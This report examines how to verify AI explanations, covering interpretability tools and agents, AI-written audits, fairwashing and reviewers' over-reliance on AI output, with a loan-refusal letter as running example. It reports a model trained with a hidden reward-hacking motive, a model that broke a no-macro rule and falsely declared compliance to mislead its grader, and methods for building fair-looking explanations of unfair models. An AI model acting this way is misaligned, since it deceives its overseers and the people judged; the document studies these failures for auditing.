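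Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about particular people or quotations. The researchers who later tested the method's robustness report that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. A reviewer who accepted every claim would therefore be wrong about 36% of the themes and 76% of the details.

Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes, give more weight to a specific claim if it recurs, and check what they can against the original text. They also deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

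The evidence for these reading rules covers only claims about the input text, because the researchers could check those. A reviewer can read the couplet and see that it has no white jacket, but cannot tell from reading a transcript whether the model represented it as a test. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same verbaliser writes every description and could repeat a habit from training at ten tokens in a row. A repeated claim is a good reason to run another experiment, such as the champagne test, but the repetition cannot replace that experiment.

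The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. The researchers say that running the method on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor therefore has to choose which parts to describe, and should explain in the report how they were chosen.

### A good reconstruction from false descriptions

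In August 2026, researchers tested how much the finished descriptions depend on the guesses that start the training. They ran Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what Claude wrote in its guesses.

Irrelevant additions did little harm. When every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence within fewer than 100 steps, out of about 780. Because the sentence was always the same, it gave the reconstructor no information and took up space that the verbaliser could use for something informative.

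The researchers then asked Claude to write false guesses related to the text. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each claim was true of its text.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
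| FVE before rewarded training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after rewarded training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before rewarded training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after rewarded training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended up rebuilding activations almost equally well, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. Rewarded training also reduced the share of true claims in the ordinary system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude systems stayed roughly flat during training, so this decline may not happen in every model.

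Part of the explanation may be that Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods. Earlier work had found that most of the reconstruction accuracy comes from the paragraph about the final token. When the researchers trained a system on that paragraph alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have carried information. If a text about textiles regularly leads to false claims about Portuguese fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn to infer textiles from mentions of Portugal. This would also fit Anthropic's translation test, because the false claim gives the same clue in French.

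A reviewer therefore can't accept a system's descriptions just because it has a high FVE. A high score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but false sentences can carry that information too. For example, the Opus 4.6 system had an FVE of about 0.61, lower than either Qwen system, yet a much larger share of its claims were true.

The test has important limits. Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the researchers trained on 20,000 documents instead of the 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration. An AI grader alone judged whether claims were true, and its instructions differed from those in Anthropic's study, so the 7.6% is not directly comparable with the 64% for themes. Both graders also checked claims against the text, because nobody had a correct account of the computation to check them against. The result shows why Anthropic needed the training data and the other experiments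 to support the descriptions in the Opus 4.6 audit, but it does not show that those descriptions were false.

### Agents that explain circuits

Some researchers want to explain how a model computes its answer as well as what it represents. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that together perform a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information between tokens. People have worked out a few circuits by hand, and AI agents can now run similar experiments and write up what each component does.

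An obvious way to check such an agent is to give it a circuit that experts have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 this way on six published tasks. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations appeared competitive with the experts'. On closer examination, the researchers found several problems with the comparison.

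The expert answers were not always right. A published study had labelled one component of a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers examined the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An evaluation that treated the published label as correct would have penalised the agent for a result that the researchers' check supported.

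The agent may also have known some answers already. The best-known circuit identifies who receives something in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked directly, Claude listed that circuit's components and their functions without running any experiments. During the analysis, it had not said that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers were imperfect. A reviewer who looked only for copied wording or suspiciously high scores would probably have missed the problem.

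Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was using its experimental results by mixing them with shuffled copies. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled copies made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain its performance. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed. The test can't show why, since the agent may have picked out the real results despite the noise or relied on memory instead.

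The researchers also propose a check that needs no expert answer. If an agent claims that two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. They used this to score how well an agent had grouped the heads. The experts' groups scored well above random ones on all five tasks tested, and the agent's groups usually scored between the two. But the test only checks the grouping, so an agent could group two heads correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

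In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used circuits whose functions they knew in advance, which avoided both disputed and memorised answers. Their benchmark has 84 small models, each trained to follow a known program, with 163 components in total. An agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times.

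The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations. Human raters gave these explanations an average of 1.94 out of 2 on a sample of 17 components. Testing the explanations was harder, as the results for three of the models show. The last column comes from a separate trial in which people judged ten descriptions of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

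| Agent's model | Component's role classified correctly | Description quality (0 to 1) | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error | Correct on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 1.71 | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 1.24 | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 1.41 | 80% | 1 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests more often missed part of the claim. Gemini had the highest description score on the benchmark but did worst on the real circuit. It treated components that merely correlated with the answer as if they caused it. Ten descriptions are too few to rank the models, and stronger models have since appeared. Still, Gemini's results are a reason not to assume that an agent that does well on small artificial circuits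 will do well on a real one.

Khan and colleagues also compared their procedure with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Both agents used the same Claude model, and each identified the overall task 76.7% of the time. Claude Code intervened on a component of the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the model, and in 4 it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model, so a correct description of the task was not evidence that the agent had tested how the model performed it.

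A reviewer should therefore read the experiment log as well as the conclusion. She can check whether the agent intervened on the component, whether its code ran, and whether the result could have refuted the claim. She can also see which explanations remain unresolved. If an agent in this benchmark found no support for any proposal after three attempts, it kept the last one as a tentative explanation, which might look finished in a summary. Khan and colleagues recommend that failed and incomplete experiments "remain visible for human review".

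### Expert ratings and practical use

When no right answer exists, an organisation may ask experts whether an explanation seems sound. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such ratings predict an explanation's usefulness. They had trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other, and wanted to know how its play had changed during training.

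Three experts on language models that play Diplomacy rated 54 AI-generated hypotheses without knowing where each one came from. They said whether they could apply each hypothesis clearly to new examples and whether they would want to explore it. Fourteen of the hypotheses came from a language model that had read layers of summaries of the games. For the other 40, the researchers ran the game records through another model and looked for features that became more or less active as training progressed. Twenty of these hypotheses described single features and 20 described groups of related features.

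The researchers also tested whether each hypothesis helped three AI judges tell which of two short excerpts came from early in training and which from late. The judges did this with and without the hypothesis, and the hypothesis passed if it improved their accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

| Source of the hypothesis | Experts found it helpful | Experts found it clear | Passed the prediction test |
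|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of whole games | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The hypotheses that experts liked best were the least useful for prediction. The comparison is partly unfair to these hypotheses, because they often described strategies that develop over a whole game, while the judges saw excerpts of only 250 tokens. The researchers had also chosen excerpts in which the relevant behaviour was supposed to appear, which is easier for a feature with a measured activation.

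In a follow-up study, 32 people did the same task with 18 of the hypotheses. Learning that the model increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area" raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points. Only one hypothesis from the summaries helped. Another, that the model switched into foreign languages, had raised the AI judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's by 28, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. The study collected 277 responses, or about 15 per hypothesis, so the individual figures are imprecise, but they show that a test with AI judges cannot establish whether an explanation will help people.

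Yan and colleagues also put ten hypotheses from the groups of features into the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score over ten games was 14.2% higher than without them. The researchers did not test the ten separately, so some may have been useless. But a hypothesis can't improve play just by sounding interesting to an expert. An auditor could set a similar test by asking what someone should be able to predict or change if a finding is true.

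### Audit reports written by AI

An audit report combines all these difficulties, because the agent that writes it also chooses what to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such agents on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited the supposed biases of the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour and submit a report.

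According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% when they did not. The autoencoders helped, but every attempt ended with a report, so at least 85 of every 100 reports from agents that had them still missed the motive. The researchers could tell which reports had missed it because they already knew the motive, but nobody auditing a new model would have that answer to check against.

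Agents that could search only the model's initial training data did better than those that could also search data from the later stages. The agents with more data tended to assume that the problem had arisen in the later stages and mostly searched those, but the documents that explained the motive were in the initial data. A reviewer should therefore check which of the available data the agent searched.

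Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To check the grading, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the AI grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They then used the final instructions for every report. This is a sensible way to build a grader, but its agreement on those 22 reports can't show how accurate it is on others, because the researchers adjusted the instructions to fit those 22. Grading more reports by hand afterwards would have measured that accuracy.

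Some AI-written findings reach the public in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce one from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It concerned a training task that forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used a macro and added a line to its script saying that it had used none. The natural language autoencoder described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing about misleading anyone.

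A person can verify much of that finding by reading the instructions and the script, where the macro and the false declaration appear. There is no comparable record of the motive, and the evidence for it is the autoencoder's description and how well that description fits the behaviour. Anthropic says it tries to corroborate such findings with independent methods "before fully trusting them", which leaves open what it does when the attempt fails. A developer could make its system cards easier to check by stating, for each finding, which parts a person verified and how, and which parts rest on the AI's description alone.

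## Where ethical judgement comes in

The corrected loan letter names the applicant's postcode as a reason for the refusal, and the expert has confirmed that it was one. Somebody still has to decide whether the lender should refuse people loans because of where they live.

An accurate letter leaves four questions open:

- Is the postcode a permissible reason?
- What does the lender owe the applicant?
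- May the lender simplify the explanation or withhold part of it?
- Who answers for the refusal?

Whether a lender's reasons for a decision are acceptable and whether it explains them well are separate questions. A lender could be completely open about an unacceptable reason, or use only acceptable reasons but explain them so badly that nobody can contest a mistake.

### Whether the postcode is a permissible reason

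A lender can defend using postcodes by arguing that if it ignores a higher default rate in one district, it will pass the losses on to borrowers elsewhere. The objections are that the applicant is judged by her neighbours' conduct, and that a postcode can stand in for a characteristic the lender is not allowed to consider. *FairLay-ML* (2024), which describes a tool for finding unfairness in software, reports that machine-learning systems have often turned out to use zip codes as a proxy for race.

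Whether the postcode is a proxy here depends on facts outside the model. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines a proxy relative to background knowledge, such as a known link between a district and an ethnic group. One of its theorems is that no variable is a proxy if the background knowledge does not mention the protected attribute. A program with no data linking postcodes to that attribute will therefore not flag the postcode, and a reviewer should not take this as evidence that the postcode is not a proxy.

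A reason can predict defaults well and still be unacceptable. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, compared a risk score that ignored race and gender with one that used them. The second score would have corrected inaccuracies in loan pricing. It would also have cut approval rates for Black borrowers by more than 3 percentage points and raised them by about 1 point for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Few people would say the lender should use race just because the score would be more accurate. But the comparison also suggests that leaving an attribute out can hurt some borrowers, because their loans are then mispriced. Whoever decides whether the postcode is an acceptable reason should also ask who would be worse off if it were removed.

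The same factor can be acceptable in one decision and not in another. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested which factors influence language models that screen job candidates. One model, QwQ-32B, selected candidates for interview 4 percentage points more often when their Spanish was better. That seems reasonable if the job involves Spanish-speaking customers, but hard to defend if the employer never asked for Spanish. The researchers use "bias" only for a systematic shift in decisions, and leave the question of whether the shift is improper to a later audit.

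### What the lender owes the applicant

European law gives the applicant a right to an explanation, but a lender can comply with it and still treat her badly. She needs reasons she can contest and some idea of what would change the outcome, but a reason that meets one need may not meet the other. She has most cause to contest the use of her postcode, but knowing about it won't help her change the outcome unless she is willing to move. A lender that included only reasons people can act on would leave the postcode out, which was the fault in the original letter.

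Equally accurate explanations can also leave two people with very different prospects. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research in which people with lower incomes, less education and more debt faced systematically higher barriers to reversing an algorithm's decision. Suppose a lender tells two applicants to bring their repayments below 40% of income. One does it next week from savings, and the other needs three years. Both letters are faithful to the model, so checking them against it would not lead a reviewer to the ethical question of whether the lender should offer the second applicant another route.

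The lender may also owe something to people who have not complained. If an officer reverses this refusal because the estate is new, the applicant gets her loan, but her neighbours still lose points for the same postcode.

### When the lender may simplify or withhold

Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. A reasonable test for an omission is whether the missing fact would change what the applicant does, including whether she contests the refusal. By that test, the lender could leave out her income but not the postcode.

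Withholding a reason is harder to justify. If a refusal followed from a fraud check, naming the exact pattern would teach fraudsters how to avoid it. That might justify keeping the pattern from the applicant, but the reviewer needs to see it to judge whether the check is fair. Sparing the lender embarrassment doesn't justify withholding anything. An outsider often can't tell whether a lender withheld a reason to prevent fraud or to avoid embarrassment.

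### How an explanation can hide an unfair model

Several explanations often fit the same decisions, so an organisation can choose one that makes an unfair model look fair, a practice called fairwashing. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a program can do this systematically.

They trained one model to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another to predict whether an offender in Florida would reoffend within two years. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of people who received a given prediction, so a 13-point gap is 0.13. Their program, LaundryML, then searched for short lists of if-then rules that reproduced a model's decisions with a smaller gap. It looked for the lowest value of:

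(1 − β) × share of decisions that differ from the model's + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A higher β puts more weight on looking fair and less on matching the model. A higher λ favours shorter lists. For each model, the researchers picked the rule list that matched it best among those that at least halved the gap.

| | Income model | Reoffending model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups in the model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
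| Gap in the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Decisions on which the two agreed | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Rank of the sensitive attribute (sex or race) in the model | 2nd | 5th |
| Its rank in the rule list | Last | 13th |

An auditor who saw only the rule list for the income model would conclude that sex hardly mattered, although it was the model's second most important input. The rule list for the reoffending model is less convincing because its predictions differed from the model's in a quarter of cases, which an auditor who could query the model would notice.

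Explanations for individuals were easier to manipulate because the rules had to match only one decision. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose closest matches in the data also showed a gap. At the highest β, the program found rules for each woman that gave the same result with no gap. A person who receives one explanation of one decision therefore has almost no protection against fairwashing.

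Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such rules could also justify decisions about people outside the original group, and that the manipulation transferred from one model to another. Several of the same researchers worked on the earlier study, so this follow-up isn't an independent replication.

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied a related trick that is closer to the loan letter, because every explanation is true. The explanations name changes that would have reversed a decision. In their fictional example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work, but does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

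The researchers simulated such a provider on census data by withholding any explanation that mentioned sex, marital status or relationship. The provider claimed to choose whichever explanation changed the fewest features. An auditor who checked this claim on 10 people found nothing wrong, but 8 of the first 100 cases showed it was false. Random variation in the software also made detection harder. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the censored explanations changed fewer features on average than the uncensored ones, so they looked better by the provider's stated standard.

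Hinns and colleagues conclude that organisations should set a standard procedure in advance instead of relying on auditors to catch manipulation afterwards. A lender could adopt a written rule that every refusal letter must name each input that would have reversed the decision if replaced with a typical value. Under that rule, the letter would have included the postcode whether or not anyone felt awkward about it. The provider could still choose a convenient "typical value", so the lender would need to fix that as well.

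An explanation can leave out an ethical problem without anyone intending it. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 judged pairs of invented loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the first application but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the second. Over 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. A reviewer reading one of these explanations would have seen ordinary financial reasoning and no sign of an ethical question.

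### Choosing not to know

Reviewers can also miss an ethical problem because they prefer not to look. Chan (2026, *Preference for Explainable AI*) had people act as loan officers for a private US lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. The study had 2,512 online participants, according to Rand (2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). They saw pairs of unemployed borrowers, one with a predicted default risk below 10% and one above 90%, and could fund both or follow the AI's recommendation and fund one. Many could also choose whether to see the prediction and an explanation of it.

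Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1 if the loan was repaid. *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the working paper, says that those whose bonus depended on repayment were 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, more likely to avoid the explanation, which implies that avoidance rose from about 45% to about 54%. The Harvard Business School AI Institute gives a gap of about 10 points for a condition that drew attention to a fairness audit.

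Participants might have skipped the explanations because reading them was a chore. To test this, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, described in the registered plan as an odd or even phone number (Chan, 2025, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*). The gap between the two bonus schemes almost vanished. This is good evidence that the bonus made people avoid what the explanation might reveal about discrimination, but it does not explain why many people with a fixed bonus also declined to look.

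Seeing an explanation that race and gender had raised the predicted risk made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally, according to Altiorem. This implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most people still didn't equalise the loans, and it isn't obvious that they should have, since lending $10,000 to someone who will probably default may not help that person. The explanation gave participants the chance to weigh that concern against the discrimination, which those who skipped it didn't have to do.

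Other participants could reduce the earnings of people who had accepted biased recommendations to earn a bonus. Altiorem reports that the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the recommendations.

A second experiment found a more innocent reason for neglecting explanations. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had earned a professional certificate during those years. This made an explanation more valuable, because it would show whether the AI had misread the gap. But the amount participants would pay for one fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only after someone guided them through the logic. An officer who knows about the new estate could likewise be so sure of her own information that she never checks whether the model penalised the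 applicant for living there.

These were online participants with a dollar at stake. A professional reviewer has duties that they did not, but may also have a much larger bonus to protect. Harvard Business Review quotes Chan as arguing that organisations cannot leave the use of explanations entirely to individual choice when incentives favour wilful blindness. For a lender, the simplest response is to show reviewers the full list of contributions by default and to prevent anyone whose pay depends on the loan book from deciding whether a reason is permissible.

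### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Besides the danger that people don't see an explanation, a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin raises a concern about how explanations affect people who do. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court ruling made with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

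The intention to appeal was 5.26 on a seven-point scale without an explanation, 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the one about the recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of being treated with respect.

This could be a real gain in legitimacy. A court that explains itself treats people with more respect, and someone who understands a sound ruling can avoid the cost and strain of a hopeless appeal. The averages also stayed above the middle of the scale, so the explanations had not eliminated people's willingness to appeal.

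But the general explanation lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the other explanation did (by 0.80, against 0.93), although people can't judge whether their own ruling was right from knowing how an AI system works in general. It may have reassured litigants with strong cases as easily as those with weak ones. The press release doesn't compare sound and unsound rulings, and people who imagine losing in court may behave differently from people who have lost.

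Whether fewer appeals are good news depends on which ones disappear. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. In this invented example, two kinds of explanation both cut appeals by a third:

| | Appeals | Appeals from people wrongly refused | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Explanation that gives the real reasons | 200 | 70 | 35% |
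| Explanation that only reassures | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The real reasons persuade people with weak cases to give up and help ten more people with strong cases to recognise that they have one. The reassuring text discourages everyone equally, so 20 people who would have got their refusal reversed no longer appeal. A lender that counted only appeals would think the two explanations equally successful. It should also track how many refusals it reverses, provided that the people who hear the appeals can recognise a bad refusal. A fairwashed explanation would do more damage than the reassuring one, because it would leave out the reason that gives someone a case.

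### Whether AI can help with the judgement

If people avoid uncomfortable reasons and accept soothing ones, they may want an AI system's help with the ethics as well. Supporters of this use argue that AI can apply the same standard to the last letter of the month as to the first, and can raise considerations a busy committee has overlooked. There is some evidence for the second claim. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest which features of an application might sway a decision, then tested the suggestions and found effects of English proficiency and formal writing that earlier manual analysis had not covered.

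People also rate AI's ethical advice highly. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas from a *New York Times* column with that of the column's author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters were members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy, none of whom knew which advice was which. Their ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between the two sources. When they had to choose, they preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time. The expert panel preferred it 55.5% of the time, but was too small for that figure to mean much.

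In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. Among those who saw both pieces of advice with their sources, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% of those who saw them without sources. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current model might do better. But the participants judged whether advice seemed useful, and moral advice can seem useful and still be wrong.

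The claim about consistency has weaker support. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an early study, found that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on the question's wording. Newer models may be more consistent, but consistency can be misleading, as when GPT-5.2 spared the women in both versions of the car dilemma.

Advice can also influence a reviewer without improving her reasoning. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's recommendations moved people's judgements even when it gave no argument, so it cannot have changed their minds in those cases by raising a consideration they had neglected. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) gives reasons a larger role, but suggests that they work partly because people see an AI that gives reasons as unbiased and "ethically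 literate". In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them. Reviewers may therefore be influenced as much by who they think is advising them as by what the advice says.

The opposing view is that ethical judgement requires a human even if the AI's advice is excellent. An AI system cannot answer to the applicant or lose its job, and it loses nothing by apologising. It also lacks standing, the position that entitles someone to decide on behalf of others. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, also worry that users may credit language models with a moral agency they do not have. A decision about the postcode also requires knowledge of the people who live there, which may not be in any file.

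The experiments do not refute this view, because an adviser can be useful without being entitled to decide. However, the argument applies only to people who have the accountability and the knowledge. A clerk in another city who approves letters all day has no more information about the estate than the model and may have no power to change the policy. Replacing the AI's judgement with the clerk's would mean that a human decides, but it would not meet the reasons for wanting one.

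The two positions are largely compatible. A lender could ask an AI system for the strongest objections to using postcodes and for groups that the policy might affect, then check both against real data. The decision would then come from someone who can change the policy, hear from residents and explain the choice to a regulator.

### Who answers for the decision

The clerk is in the position of what Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, while the system and the organisations behind it escape blame. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* examined high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. University of Miami's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes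 the underlying problem as a mismatch between control and responsibility.

A reviewer of explanations easily fits this description. Suppose she has six minutes for each letter, cannot rerun the model and has no say over its inputs, but her initials go on every letter she approves. If a regulator later finds that the postcode was a proxy for ethnicity, the lender can point to her initials. Green warns that blame falls on human overseers, and here the explanation makes the reviewer easier to blame, because a fluent reason in the file makes it look as if she had everything she needed to object.

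The blame can become more personal when employees have to put the AI's reasons into their own words. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) draws on a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Employees had to justify decisions they had not made and often did not fully understand, and they rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. A bank employee who rewrites a refusal to make it kinder is responsible for any error she introduces, and may also seem responsible for errors that were already in the AI's output.

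People can also assign responsibility to the AI, which can't bear it. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described an AI as an employee, managers assigned 9 percentage points less accountability for errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. However, MIT IDE notes that the overall differences between groups were generally not statistically significant, and that the difference was large only among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees".

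A lender can avoid both outcomes by assigning responsibility for each kind of fault to whoever could have prevented it. For the loan letter, that might look like this:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer had the full list of contributions and enough time, but missed the postcode | The reviewer | The reviewer |
| The software showed her only the reasons that the letter already gave | Whoever specified the review screen | That person and the manager who approved it |
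| She had two minutes for a check that takes six | The manager who set the quota | The manager |
| The letter was accurate, but the lender should not have used postcodes | The executives who approved the model's inputs | The executives |
| She objected to the postcode and nobody acted | Whoever received the objection | That person |

Under this arrangement, the reviewer must still look at the contributions, including the uncomfortable ones, and report any reason that seems improper, even if she can't change it. If the lender also wants to hold her responsible for the use of postcodes, it must give her the authority to stop every letter that relies on one.

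## How often reviewers accept wrong explanations

In experiments, people have accepted between 0% and 80% of the wrong answers an AI system gave them. The rate depends on how easily they can check the answer, how much they know about the subject and what the system shows them alongside the answer. Most of these experiments measure how often people accept wrong answers rather than wrong explanations, because it is easier to establish whether a diagnosis is right than whether the reasons given for it are faithful. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how often a reviewer would approve a letter that leaves out the postcode.

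### Why people accept wrong output

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Earlier reviews they cite linked automation bias more closely to mental load than to multitasking, so it can affect even a reviewer whose only task is reading letters. People are more likely to trust output when they shouldn't if it is hard to verify. A very accurate system can make this worse, because people who think it reliable often stop checking its output. Romeo and Conti also note that people may rely too much on a model that confirms what they already believe, which would make sign errors like the one about a "critical" credit history easy to miss.

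People can also mistake good writing for competence. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed an AI's recommendations more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Judging people's competence by their explanations is fairly sensible, since someone who can explain every step of a calculation usually knows how to do it. It is less reliable with language models, whose prose can stay good while their answers get worse. This happened when Ajmal M. and colleagues removed clues from their diagnostic cases.

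In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose whether to defer to an AI by weighing the effort of checking its answer against what they would gain from a right answer, though not necessarily consciously. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. If a question is about a short passage, reading the AI's rationale takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the rationale should make little difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this could be why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations.

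Five studies with 731 online participants tested the theory using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could see the mistake.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
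|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path to an easy maze | None, as predicted |
| Added it to a medium maze | No clear effect, although they had predicted a reduction |
| Added it to a hard maze | Lower |
| Gave the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | Higher, and about the same as with no explanation |
| Turned the highlighted path blue where it crossed a wall | Fell to 0%, among only 15 participants |
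| Raised the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Lower |

The effect of the bonus makes sense. If the AI is wrong about one maze in five, a participant who always accepts its suggestion still collects four bonuses out of five. By checking perfectly, they would earn at most another 0.2 cents per maze at the low rate and 10 cents at the high one. Reviewers of loan letters have even less to gain if nobody follows up their mistakes. In the review budget, 4% of the letters were wrong, so someone who approved a random batch unread would be right about 96% of the time.

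The theory has some weaknesses. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium maze was not hard enough for the explanation to help. This is plausible, but the same argument could explain away any null result unless researchers measure the effort beforehand. The mazes also suit the theory unusually well, because each wrong explanation contained a visible error, such as a path through a wall. A letter that omits the postcode contains no such error. A written rationale is also less like the highlighted path than like the list of directions, which did no better than a suggestion with no explanation.

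### Studies of lay people

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made checking as difficult as they could. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

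Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc rationale defending the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
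| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
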